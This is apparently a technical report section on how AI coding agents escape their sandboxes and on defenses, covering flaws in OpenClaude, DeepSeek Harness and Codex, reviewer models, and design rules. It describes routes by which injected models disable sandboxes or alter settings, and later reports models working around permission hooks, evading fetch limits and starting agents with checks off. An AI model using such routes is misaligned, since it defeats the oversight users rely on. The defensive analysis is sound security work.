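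Eye tracking could help explain the result by distinguishing people who never looked at the path from those who read it and approved anyway. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) combined eye tracking with interaction logs in a study of 36 people supervising a programming agent. The participants were often confident while missing hidden defects.

If many more people refused after seeing the real path, Wiz would have good evidence that the old prompts caused harm that users could have prevented. If hardly anyone did, the case for blaming users would be no stronger, because even an accurate prompt would have proved a weak safeguard, and vendors would have more reason to block such writes by default.

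## When the agent's own call decides whether the sandbox applies

Even an accurate approval prompt protects Ana only if commands cannot leave the sandbox without it. Three flaws from 2026 let the model bypass the prompt. OpenClaude let the model set a flag that turned the sandbox off, DeepSeek Harness let a sandboxed command change the session's settings, and Codex ran certain commands outside the sandbox based on their names. These flaws let a command run with no boundary, whereas the Codex flaw of September 2025 let the model move the boundary.

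### A flag in OpenClaude's tool call

OpenClaude is an open-source coding agent for the command line. Its tool for running shell commands had an optional argument with which the model could ask to run a command unsandboxed. According to GitHub's *OpenClaude Sandbox Bypass via Model-Controlled `dangerouslyDisableSandbox` Input* (2026), the harness made the decision roughly like this:

```
Should this command run in the sandbox?
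    sandbox not enabled                        -> no
    flag set, and settings allow unsandboxed   -> no    <-- WRONG
    otherwise                                  -> yes
```

OpenClaude's default settings allowed unsandboxed commands, so a model that followed a prompt injection could run any command outside the sandbox by adding the flag. Its developers had already written in their trust model that the agent "is not a trusted principal".

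Let *f*(*a*) be true if call *a* sets the flag, and *g*(*u*) true if the user's settings allow unsandboxed commands. OpenClaude turned the sandbox off whenever

*f*(*a*) ∧ *g*(*u*),

where ∧ means "and". With the default settings *g*(*u*) is always true, which leaves only *f*(*a*), the model's own choice. The invariance test would have exposed this as soon as a developer sent two replies that differed only in the flag. Users could close the gap by changing the setting, because the harness then ignored the flag.

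The developers fixed the flaw in version 0.5.1, and OSV's *CVE-2026-42074* (2026) gives it a score of 9.3. The advisory's tests provide less evidence than a reader might expect from that score. One copies the deciding function and confirms that it chooses "no sandbox". The other checks that a scripted model can send the flag, but never starts OpenClaude. Neither test shows whether a separate permission prompt would have appeared before the command ran. The function was still wrong, because a sandbox has to work even when no one is monitoring the agent.

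Claude Code has a parameter with the same name, and Snowflake's *Cortex Code CLI sandbox* describes an agent with the same setting and the same default. Snowflake's agent, however, asks the user before it runs a command outside the sandbox, as Claude Code does in its manual mode. The condition then becomes

*f*(*a*) ∧ *g*(*u*) ∧ *y*,

where *y* is Ana's answer to this particular request, so the flag alone no longer removes the sandbox.

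The setting behind *g*(*u*) needs protection too. Anthropic notes that before version 2.1.285 of Claude Code, a project's settings could turn the parameter back on after a user had turned it off, so whoever wrote a project Ana downloaded could override her choice. Now, if she turns the parameter off, a project's settings can't turn it back on.

### A control interface within the sandbox's reach

In August 2026, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released DeepSeek Harness, an open-source program for running coding agents. The user works in a browser page, which sends instructions to a control interface on the same computer. That interface can also change a session's settings, including whether the session's commands run in a sandbox.

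OX Research's *CVE-2026-82533* reports that a sandboxed command could also use the interface. The sandbox limited where commands could write but not what they could connect to, and the interface required no credentials. With one request, a command could switch its session to full access and turn off approval prompts. Every later command ran with the user's rights.

The user never saw a prompt. According to The Hacker News' *DeepSeek Harness Flaw Let AI Agents Disable Their Own File Sandbox* (2026), the harness asked for approval only when a command requested more access than its session already had. Sending the request needed no extra access, and the request then changed the session's access.

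OX's researchers tested the flaw by starting two sessions on one computer with the same default settings. In one, the agent first sent the request that removed the sandbox. Both sessions then ran the same command, which tried to write to a folder outside the workspace. The write succeeded in the session that had sent the request, and the sandbox blocked it in the other.

The blocked session rules out the simpler explanations that the sandbox never started or that its rules already allowed writing to that folder. The request was the only difference, so it must have removed the limit. The comparison doesn't show how often an attacker's text would get a model to send the request.

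The session's log recorded the change as the user's because the harness could not distinguish Ana's browser from the agent's command, which made the harness a confused deputy. The simplest form of the invariance test also misses this flaw, because it compares two calls with the same *u*, and here a call could rewrite *u* itself, including Ana's settings. To catch the flaw, a developer has to let a command run and then check whether the policy for the next command has changed.

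OX reported the flaw on 24 August to VulnCheck, a security company that assigns CVE numbers. DeepSeek released a fix three days later in version 0.1.2-alpha.1, and OX confirmed on 30 August that it worked. The first fixed version on npm, the registry many developers use to install such tools, was 0.1.2-alpha.2.

VulnCheck's *DeepSeek Harness &lt; 0.1.2-alpha.1 Authentication Bypass via Host Header Spoofing* scores the flaw 9.4 and classifies it as CWE-807, reliance on untrusted inputs in a security decision. That class would also suit the working-directory flaws in Codex and Cursor better than the classes they were assigned. The score is close to OpenClaude's, but VulnCheck counted harm to other systems and passive user interaction, which the OpenClaude record does not.

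VulnCheck's description focuses on a different attacker, someone on another computer who reaches the interface through a tunnel or a forwarded port. The interface trusted a request if it contained an address that looked local, and the sender could put any address there. Checking where the connection really came from would stop this outsider but not the agent, whose commands run on the same computer. To keep the agent out, a developer has to block connections from the sandbox to the interface or require a secret that sandboxed commands cannot get. A secret stored in an ordinary file would not have worked in DeepSeek Harness, because its sandbox did not restrict file reads.

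OpenAI says if users turn on both network access and the filtering proxy in Codex, the proxy still blocks connections to the computer it runs on unless users make an exception.

A smaller flaw that became public in July similarly involved misidentifying the source of a request. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-64651* (2026) concerns a package that connects a harness to the coding agent OpenCode. The package accepted requests from any process whose command line contained the path of an approved helper program. Untrusted code in the sandbox could therefore use tools on the host, such as one for looking up secrets, without the model issuing a tool call.

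### Commands that Codex trusted by name

Codex had a list of commands that it treated as harmless and ran outside the sandbox without approval (Fogel, 2026, *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 5*, part of Pillar's series). The list identified several Git commands by name and ignored their arguments, which the model wrote. One of these commands normally only displays information, but its options can make it write text of the caller's choosing to a file. The model could use it to change a project's Git settings so that the user's next ordinary Git command started another program.

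Codex used the list to decide both whether to ask for Ana's approval and whether to sandbox the command, but it could have made these decisions separately. A command that only displays information may not need her approval, but it can usually run inside a sandbox. If Codex had skipped the prompt but kept the sandbox, a rule making Git's settings read-only, like the one Codex has now, would have blocked the write.

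Fogel reported the flaw on 7 January through Bugcrowd, a company that handles such reports for OpenAI. Bugcrowd's staff could not reproduce it at first because the model refused to follow the planted instruction. Fogel replied that refusal is a matter of chance, and a model might refuse nine times and comply on the tenth. OpenAI accepted the report on 22 January, scored the flaw 8.6, the same as the working-directory flaw, and released the fix on 4 February.

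*WS-2026-0013* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of the security company Mend.io, reports that Codex now inspects the arguments of Git commands and asks for approval unless a command only reads. It also notes that the flaw has no CVE number, so a company that tracks only CVE records would have missed it.

OpenAI's developers fixed a similar mistake before this one and another after it. OSV's *CVE-2025-54558* (2025) records that Codex before version 0.9.0 automatically approved a file-search tool even with options that can start other programs. In April 2026, according to the company Backslash Security, version 0.128.0 stopped automatically approving Git commands with an option that changes the directory they work in. To keep a list of automatically approved programs safe, developers have to know every option of every program on it, including options added later.

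### Asking to leave the sandbox

A model may have a good reason to leave the sandbox, such as to download a library the project needs. In Codex, the model can mark a call as a request for wider access and add a short reason. By default, Codex shows the request to the user and waits for an answer. Cursor 2.0 also required the user's approval.

Both products can now send these requests to a second model instead. OpenAI introduced its version, Auto-review, in April 2026. Cursor made a feature of the same name its recommended default on 29 May, according to Cursor's *Run Modes*. Claude Code's auto mode works similarly, and by November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

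OpenAI's *Auto-review* and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describe how each company's reviewer works. The three products differ mainly in the information the reviewer gets and what happens after a denial.

| | Codex | Cursor | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks | the agent | the agent | the agent |
| Who decides | reviewing model | reviewing model | reviewing model |
| What the reviewer sees | the request and a shortened transcript, with tool outputs | the call and any files it chooses to read | the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, without tool outputs |
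| After a denial | the agent finds a safer way or asks the user | the agent tries another way, or insists and the user gets a prompt | the agent looks for a safer way |
| After repeated denials | Codex ends the turn | – | the user takes over approvals |

Codex ends the turn after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. Claude Code's limits are three denials in a row or 20 in a session.

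An approval from Codex's reviewer covers one action. If the reviewer denies an action, Ana can approve one retry of that exact action, but the reviewer checks the retry and may deny it again. When Ana handles requests herself, she can approve an action once, for the session or through a lasting rule, according to documentation hosted by Mintlify. For network access, OpenAI limits a session-long approval to one combination of host, protocol and port. Zed shows the requested access in its prompt, such as permission to write to a particular folder, and also lets the user choose how long it lasts.

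Permission rules that Ana saves can recreate the problem with Codex's list of safe commands. OpenAI's *Rules* explains how a rule can let every command that starts with certain words run outside the sandbox. In Claude Code, a rule that allows a command also approves an unsandboxed retry of it, even if Ana expected the command to run inside the sandbox when she wrote the rule. She can add a second rule, which takes precedence over the first, that makes Claude Code ask her whenever the model sets the flag.

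*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that about half of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Many of these rules were broad enough to cover an interpreter such as Python, which can run any code. Claude Code ignores such broad rules while auto mode is on, because otherwise the commands they cover would never reach the reviewer.

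An approval should also specify which limits remain. In one part of Codex, an approval could let a command run again but could not include the sandbox policy that should still apply, so some scripts with narrow permissions could lose their limits on the second run. OpenAI changed the request so that an approval can include a policy. A command can then get access to one more folder without getting all of Ana's rights.

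Codex blocks an action if the review cannot start, takes too long, or returns an answer Codex cannot interpret. After a timeout, it tells the agent that the timeout alone doesn't prove the action is dangerous. Cursor's path check, by contrast, allowed the action when it could not resolve a link.

### Does a reviewing model bring the problem back?

With a reviewer, a command leaves the sandbox when

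*f*(*a*) ∧ *g*(*u*) ∧ *r*(*a*, *h*),

where *h* is the part of the session's history that the reviewer sees and *r* is its decision. Ana's answer *y* belonged to *u*, but *r* is the output of another model, and its inputs include text that the agent or a stranger wrote. Strictly, then, the boundary again depends on the agent's output. Choosing automatic review is Ana's decision, but it doesn't make each later approval hers.

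In practice, a reviewer is still much better than OpenClaude's default, which amounted to an *r* that was always true. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) argues for a separate reviewer because an agent under pressure to finish its task may treat the boundary as one more obstacle. In an example from OpenAI's own use, the agents took 10,000 actions, and 720 needed review. The reviewer denied seven, and the agents stopped to ask the user about only three.

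Their reviewer also denied 99.3% of synthetic prompt-injection cases in three attack categories. Including destructive deletions and data tampering lowered the figure to 90.2%, although the researchers often agreed that the missed cases were not serious. Testers found ways to mislead the reviewer, and Trębacz and colleagues don't expect this kind of system to provide firm guarantees.

Even a miss rate of 0.7% adds up over many attempts. Suppose planted text in a popular project leads agents in 100 separate sessions to make a harmful request, and the reviewer has an independent 0.7% chance of missing each one. The chance that at least one request gets through is about 50%. The limits on repeated denials don't help, because each session starts a new count.

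The chances may also not be independent, since the text that misled the agent can mislead the reviewer too. Codex's reviewer sees tool outputs, which may contain that text. Anthropic removes tool outputs and the agent's own explanations from what its reviewer sees, so that neither can sway the reviewer toward approval. But without them, the reviewer may be unable to tell whether the agent looked up a name or invented it.

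Cursor's reviewer is more exposed because it can read files in the project. Cursor also adds any instructions in the project's settings to the user's own, unless a team's settings replace both, so the author of a downloaded project could write some of the reviewer's instructions.

Reviewers also make mistakes when there is no attacker. Anthropic's reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

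Ana might be worse than auto mode at catching dangerous commands. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

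Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes an outside test of 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, in which auto mode missed 81% of the risky actions. Many of these actions were edits to project files, and those edits never reached the reviewer.

Anthropic also commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to compare Claude's auto mode with Codex. Prompt injections succeeded 5.83% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review, and never against three Claude models in auto mode. But the latest Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks even without a reviewer, with an average success rate of 0.09%, so the difference is weak evidence about which reviewer is better. It is more useful to compare Codex with Auto-review to Codex with full access, where the attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time. Auto-review also keeps the sandbox on, though, so the reviewer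 may not account for the whole drop.

A reviewer can judge only the actions that the harness sends to it. Codex's reviewer receives only requests to cross the sandbox boundary, not actions that the sandbox already permits. Vaughan (2026) points out in *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* that users who want to check commands inside the sandbox have to write rules for them, since OpenAI has retired an older setting that did this. In DeepSeek Harness, the sandbox was removed by an ordinary command that it permitted, so a reviewer placed where Codex's is would not have received that command.

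## Design rules by late 2026, and which failures each would have stopped

Fixes and guidance from 2025 and 2026 support eight rules for confining a coding agent. Several appear in *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, by NVIDIA's AI red team. Others follow from the changes made in individual fixes.

| Short name | Rule | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| fixed boundary | Set the boundary at launch from the user's or an administrator's input. | stated in research, inferred from product fixes |
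| separate directories | Keep the command's directory apart from the policy's root. | stated in OpenAI's Codex fix |
| open roots | Hold each root as an open directory. | stated for container software and Go, inferred for agents |
| refusal | Refuse when a path cannot be resolved. | inferred from the Cursor flaw |
| confined tools | Confine the harness's own file tools too. | stated by NVIDIA |
| protected controls | Keep settings, enforcement programs and control interfaces out of the agent's reach. | stated by NVIDIA for settings, otherwise inferred |
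| outside decision | Treat wider access as a request that another party decides. | stated by NVIDIA and OpenAI |
| invariance test | Test that the policy stays the same as the model's arguments vary. | inferred, though OpenAI tests part of it |

### Setting the boundary

The harness should set the boundary before the model reads any project file, because after that a stranger's text may have influenced anything the model writes. In most products this takes little code. The harness records the launch folder, adds any folders from the user's settings, and builds every later policy from that record. An administrator can impose further limits. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes requirements that make the company's own staff run Codex in a sandbox and that users cannot override.

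*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) applies the rule more strictly in CapScope, an extension for an open-source coding agent. A separate model call receives only the user's request and the names of the project's files, and it proposes which files the task may change and which commands it may run. Ordinary code checks the proposal and freezes it before the agent opens anything. The contents of the project's files therefore cannot influence the boundary. File names could, and the tests did not cover that.

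The model can still choose where a command starts, as long as the harness stores that directory separately from the policy's root. In Codex, the type of a workspace folder doesn't record who supplied it, so the compiler can't reject one that came from the model. A developer could fix this by giving roots a type that only the launch code and the approval code can create, so that code passing the model's directory as a root would not compile.

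### Opening the right file

For file tools, the harness can open the `shop` directory at launch, keep the descriptor, and use `openat2` or `os.Root` to resolve every path the model supplies beneath that directory. This closes the gap between checking a path and using it. Public records of the agent fixes don't mention this method, so the rule comes from container software.

If a lookup fails, the harness should refuse the write or ask the user. A new file has no location yet, so the harness can resolve the folder that will contain it and create the file there.

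The same rule applies when the operating system cannot enforce a policy. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, Codex on macOS refuses to run a command in that case. On Linux and Windows it refuses policies that the available sandbox doesn't support. This is safer than Claude Code's default of running without a sandbox, but it may leave a user with an unusual set-up unable to run anything.

NVIDIA recommends confining the whole editor and everything it starts, not only shell commands. A less drastic way to cover the file tools is to run them in a small helper process under the same policy as the commands. The kernel then applies the same limit to both, so neither can follow a link out of shop.

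### Protecting the controls

NVIDIA's rule for settings files is stricter than what most products enforce. The agent must not change any agent's configuration, wherever the file is, and the editor must not let the user approve such a change. Users have to edit these files by hand, because hooks and the commands that start MCP servers often run outside the sandbox. This is inconvenient if Ana wants the agent to write a hook for her, but most people rarely change these files.

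The programs and accounts that enforce the sandbox need protection too, as do control interfaces like the one in DeepSeek Harness. In Codex's first Windows prototype, Wiesen and colleagues tried to block network access by setting environment variables that common tools obey. Any program could ignore these variables, so they gave no protection against hostile code. In the current design, a separate setup program with administrator rights creates two local Windows users for running commands, and firewall rules block one of them from the network. Codex encrypts both users' passwords and stores them where neither can read them.

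When the agent needs more access, someone other than the agent has to decide. NVIDIA says a harness should never store an approval, since a later injection could use it, whereas OpenAI lets users approve a type of action for a whole session. NVIDIA's rule is safer for each request but would add to prompt fatigue. A reasonable compromise is to store approvals only for specific objects. For example, Ana knows which files she has exposed if she adds /home/ana/shared for a session, but not if she approves "file copies".

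### A test that varies the model's arguments

A developer can run the invariance test on the whole harness, replacing the model with scripted replies and answering "no" to every approval prompt.

```
policy(u, reply):
    start the harness in a scratch project with user input u
    send it the scripted reply
    return the policy it gives the operating system, or "none"
```

base = policy(u, plain reply)
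assert base blocks a write outside the project

for each argument of the tool, including the command:
    for each test value of that argument:
        assert policy(u, reply with that value) == base

assert policy(u with another folder, plain reply) != base

run a sandboxed command, then send a second plain reply
assert the policy for the second reply == base
```

For a directory argument, the test values should include the project folder, a subfolder, an unrelated scratch folder, a link, and a nonexistent path. "None" counts as a result because a flag may turn the sandbox off. If the policy contains a random session name, the test has to remove it before comparing.

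The check on `base` guards against a harness that never starts its sandbox and so passes every comparison. The check with another folder catches a setting that the program ignores, as in Anthropic's Git server. The last check catches a command that changes the session's settings, provided the developer scripts one that tries to.

File tools that run outside the sandbox have no operating-system policy to compare, so the developer has to check whether a file in a second scratch folder changed.

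### The rules applied to the 2025 and 2026 flaws

The following judgments rest on the public records and assume that the vendor implemented the rule correctly.

| Flaw | Rule | Why it would have stopped the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, working directory | fixed boundary | the root would have stayed at the session's folder |
| Codex, working directory | separate directories | the command's directory could not have served as the root |
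| Cursor, working directory | fixed boundary | the model's directory would not have joined the writable list |
| Cursor, path check | refusal | the write would have ended when the path did not resolve |
| Cursor, path check | confined tools | the kernel would have followed the link and blocked the write |
| Claude Code, link made by a command | confined tools | the file tool would have had the same limit as the command |
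| Claude Code, link made by a command | open roots | the lookup would have failed on leaving the project |
| Claude Code, missing settings file | protected controls | no command could have created the file |
| Claude Code, worktree | protected controls (in part) | a list of Git's files is hard to complete |
| Cursor, hooks | protected controls | the agent could not have written the hooks, if the list included Claude Code's file |
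| OpenClaude, flag | outside decision | the flag would only have asked for access |
| DeepSeek Harness, control interface | protected controls | commands could not have used the interface |
| Codex, trusted Git commands | outside decision | someone would have had to approve each command that left the sandbox |
| Filesystem server and Claude Code, prefix | open roots | a neighboring folder is not below the open one, whatever its name |
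| Filesystem server, link | open roots | the lookup would have failed on leaving the allowed folder |
| Git server, repository | fixed boundary | the server would have held every path to the user's setting |
| Misleading approval prompts | confined tools | the kernel would have blocked the write until the user allowed the real folder |
| Copy over the agent's settings | protected controls | no approval could have permitted the change |

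No single rule covers most of the flaws. Fixing the boundary so that the agent's arguments can't change it directly addresses the working-directory flaws, but protecting the controls would have stopped a wider variety of flaws. Protecting the controls is also the hardest rule to follow completely, because developers have to know every file that an outside program treats as an instruction.

The test would have exposed both working-directory flaws and the OpenClaude flag. It would have exposed the trusted Git commands only if a developer had included one in the test values.

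### The limits of better checks

Most of these rules improve the harness's checks. NVIDIA points out that such checks end once a command starts another program, because the harness can't monitor that program. Attackers can also reach a blocked tool through a permitted one. NVIDIA therefore recommends that the operating system enforce the limit on writes.

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, describes a test of lists of forbidden commands. Researchers collected 1,709 such lists from GitHub, had a language model propose ways around them, and tried those in a sandbox. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists failed, depending on the type of bypass. These lists have the same weakness as Hardy's list of forbidden file names, since the author has to foresee every way to do harm.

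Checks in mature products can fail too. Entrants at the 2026 Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin had to cross a security boundary during ordinary use of a coding agent. They demonstrated vulnerabilities in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, though the vendors already knew about some of the flaws.

### CaMeL and Progent

A harness can track where a name came from instead of improving the check on the name. CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, does this for every value an agent uses. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL works.

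1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but no untrusted text, and writes a plan as a short program.
2. If the plan needs a fact from an untrusted text, a second model without tools extracts it.
3. An interpreter runs the plan and labels each value with its sources and with who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a policy checks the labels and allows or refuses the call.

A malicious web page can change a value in the plan but can't add a step. A policy can refuse a write if the page supplied its path. The harnesses with working-directory flaws kept no record of who had chosen the directory.

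The protection is strong but slow and expensive. In tests reported in *CapLite* (2026), only 20 of 13,935 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it used 93,700 tokens per task, compared with 28,000 for an undefended agent. Developers pay for models by the token, which is a small piece of text. *AttriGuard* (2026) measured delays roughly 10 to 100 times as long as without a defense.

CaMeL also completes fewer tasks. Nikolaou and colleagues ran it on 97 harmless tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and it completed 49. Some plans didn't do what the user had asked, and CaMeL's policies blocked others. A stronger model would probably write better plans, but the policies would still block some of them.

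This design suits coding poorly. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), developers have to document the format of each tool's output in advance, because the model writes the code that reads the output before it has seen any output. But a failing test can print almost anything, and the agent can't plan its edit until it has read the result.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, leave the agent unchanged and put a rule checker between it and its tools. A language model writes a policy from the user's task, listing the allowed tools and the conditions on their arguments. As the agent learns more, the model proposes changes. Let *C*(*P*) be the set of calls that policy *P* allows. A new policy *P′* takes effect without approval only if

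*C*(*P′*) ⊆ *C*(*P*).

A solver, a program that answers such logical questions exactly, checks this condition. An injection may manipulate the model that writes the policies, but it can't widen them without detection. This matches the weaker form of the invariance requirement, in which a call may shrink the writable set but only the user may enlarge it.

With GPT-4o, Progent cut the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. Shi and colleagues approved every widening automatically in these tests, so the figures don't measure the benefit of the approval step. When a person reviewed each policy on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates needed approval, which suggests that users would tolerate the approval prompts.

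Later tests were less favorable to Progent. *CapLite* recorded 676 successful attacks against it and found that it used 63,400 tokens per task. The paper's own design uses no policies or plans written by a model. It stopped every attack and used 17,100 tokens per task, but completed fewer tasks than Progent while under attack. The paper proposes a rival defense, so its comparisons need independent confirmation.

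*INFUSE* (2026), a prompt injection benchmark, is more relevant to coding agents because it adapts both designs to shell commands. Neither adaptation clearly reduced the rate of successful attacks on the five models tested. The adapted Progent also cut task success by 64–75% on three of the four models with recorded results. The paper limits this conclusion to its own adaptations. A plausible explanation is that a rule about arguments works well for an email address but poorly for a shell command, whose text may not reveal what it will do.

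### Newer designs for coding agents

CapScope divides the task among several agents and gives each only the permissions for its part. One agent runs the tests but cannot edit source files, and another edits them. If test output contains malicious instructions to change a source file, the agent that reads it lacks permission to comply.

Bouras and colleagues compared four arrangements on five small Python repairs, with 75 runs of each. Every run included a planted instruction to do something plausible but unnecessary.

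| Arrangement | Injected action carried out | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| all of the user's rights | 47 | 72 | 145 seconds |
| a fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 | 70 | 140 seconds |
| one policy written for the task | 33 | 68 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope, separate permissions per agent | 3 | 68 | 316 seconds |

The list of forbidden actions made almost no difference because the injected actions were ordinary edits and commands that no list would name. A policy for the task helped, but it had to allow every edit the repair needed, and it allowed those edits for every agent. CapScope's extra time includes repeated attempts after a refusal, which a user could have stopped, but the researchers did not measure how much of the delay came from these attempts. The experiment used one inexpensive model, so the size of the improvement may differ with other models.

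*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) comes closer to Hardy's original solution. Its agent acts by writing Haskell programs. To open a file, a program needs a value of a special type, Path, which it can derive only from a directory the developer has supplied. A program that passes an ordinary string instead fails the type check and never runs. When a program derives a path to a file, the library follows any links and rejects the path if it leads outside that directory.

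This leaves the model unable to name /home/ana/taxes, but only in programs written for the system. If the agent runs shop's existing test suite, the tests can still name any path. CapScope has a similar gap, since permission to run the tests covers whatever code they contain. Both groups therefore treat their designs as additions to an operating-system sandbox.

### A container or virtual machine around the agent

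An outer boundary covers existing programs without changing them. In *Your AI Agent Will Run Untrusted Code. Now What?*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) reviewed 14 sandboxes for Pillar Security and sorted them into four kinds.

| Kind | Example | Start-up time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| container | Daytona | about 90 milliseconds | shares the host's kernel |
| container with a substitute kernel | Modal | not given | relies on the substitute having no serious bugs |
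| small virtual machine | E2B | about 150 milliseconds | session limits and memory use |
| restrictions by the host's kernel | bubblewrap | not given | works only on the local machine |

Speed is therefore a weak argument against virtual machines. Sixty milliseconds is short compared with the time a model takes to reply, and NVIDIA also says virtualization overhead is often modest. The bigger drawback is that a virtual machine separates the agent from the user's files and tools.

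Wiesen and colleagues rejected Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine built into some editions of Windows, partly because Codex has to work on the user's actual project with the tools installed there. Windows Sandbox is also missing from the Home edition.

They also rejected AppContainer, which gives a program only the access it has declared in advance. Codex can't declare what access it will need, because it runs whatever compilers and scripts a project uses. Capsicum had a similar problem with programs that expect to open ordinary paths.

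The third option was Windows integrity labels, which stop less trusted programs from writing to more trusted files. Using them to confine Codex would have meant marking the whole project as less trusted, so any other program at that level could have written to it too.

A virtual machine also needs a boundary parameter, the list of folders it shares with the host. If the harness shared any folder the model named, the virtual machine would have the same flaw Codex had in 2025. Cohen and Fogel advise companies that run sandboxes for customers to ask whether a customer can influence what the sandbox mounts.

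Whatever the user shares is also exposed. Cohen and Fogel consider a virtual machine that holds cloud passwords hardly safer than a container that holds them. Virtual machines can also fail. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* that researchers got Claude Cowork to reach files on the user's Mac, a problem Anthropic had only partially mitigated.

Rashidi found that researchers almost never test isolation and capability designs on the same benchmark, so there is no measured ranking of the three approaches. For a product like Codex or Cursor, the eight rules come first because they fix known errors with little effort. An outer virtual machine is worth adding for unfamiliar projects because it limits the damage from undiscovered mistakes. The capability approach is promising for agents with a few well-defined tools, but there is still little evidence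 that it works for shell commands.

### Models that cross limits without an attacker

The rules matter more because models can leave their sandboxes without an attacker telling them to. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits in its web-fetching tool. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact. The short links resemble symbolic links because the address a tool checks doesn't show where the request will end up.

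A month earlier, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1, trying to finish the user's task, had sometimes worked around broken permission hooks and, very rarely, started other agents with permission checks turned off. Such cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored, which could still mean dozens per million.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a review of evaluations run inside the company's sandbox tools. No model had broken through the sandbox, but models had used various misconfigurations. Taking the writable root from the model's directory is also a misconfiguration, since the model can benefit from it without breaking anything.

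In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something useful outside. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases. Simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, reduced this by up to 96%.

Recent models also did better once outside the sandbox, behaving in misaligned ways far less often than earlier Claude models. They may have done so because they suspected a test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that in 43% of transcripts from a separate audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic judged that awareness of being tested had shaped one of the model's choices. Anthropic gave little indication of how this changed the model's behavior overall.

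If models reach outside in even a fifth of such cases, a harness that relied on them staying inside would fail regularly. A fixed boundary, protected controls and a decision on wider access made outside the agent are therefore necessary even when there is no attacker. Holding roots as open directories matters less without an attacker, because a model is unlikely to accidentally swap a folder for a link during a lookup. It could still follow an ordinary link out of the project, but a careful check of the real path would catch that.

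### Work that spans several directories

A fixed boundary can still cover work across several repositories, because the rule limits who can add a folder, not how many folders there are. Codex already lets users add them.

Ana may not know in advance which folders a task needs. OpenAI avoids this problem for its own staff by making a whole folder called "development" writable. The model can't change that boundary, and developers see few permission prompts. But if the model is misled in even one session, it could change every project in the folder.

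Predicting which folders each task needs gives a tighter boundary, but the prediction is sometimes wrong. In two of CapScope's 75 runs, the repair failed because the initial permissions left out an edit it required. These were small tasks, and Bouras and colleagues expect that large changes could produce more omissions. They had turned off user approval for the experiment. In ordinary use, the agent could ask for the missing folder, and the harness would show Ana the folder's real path and add it only if she agreed.
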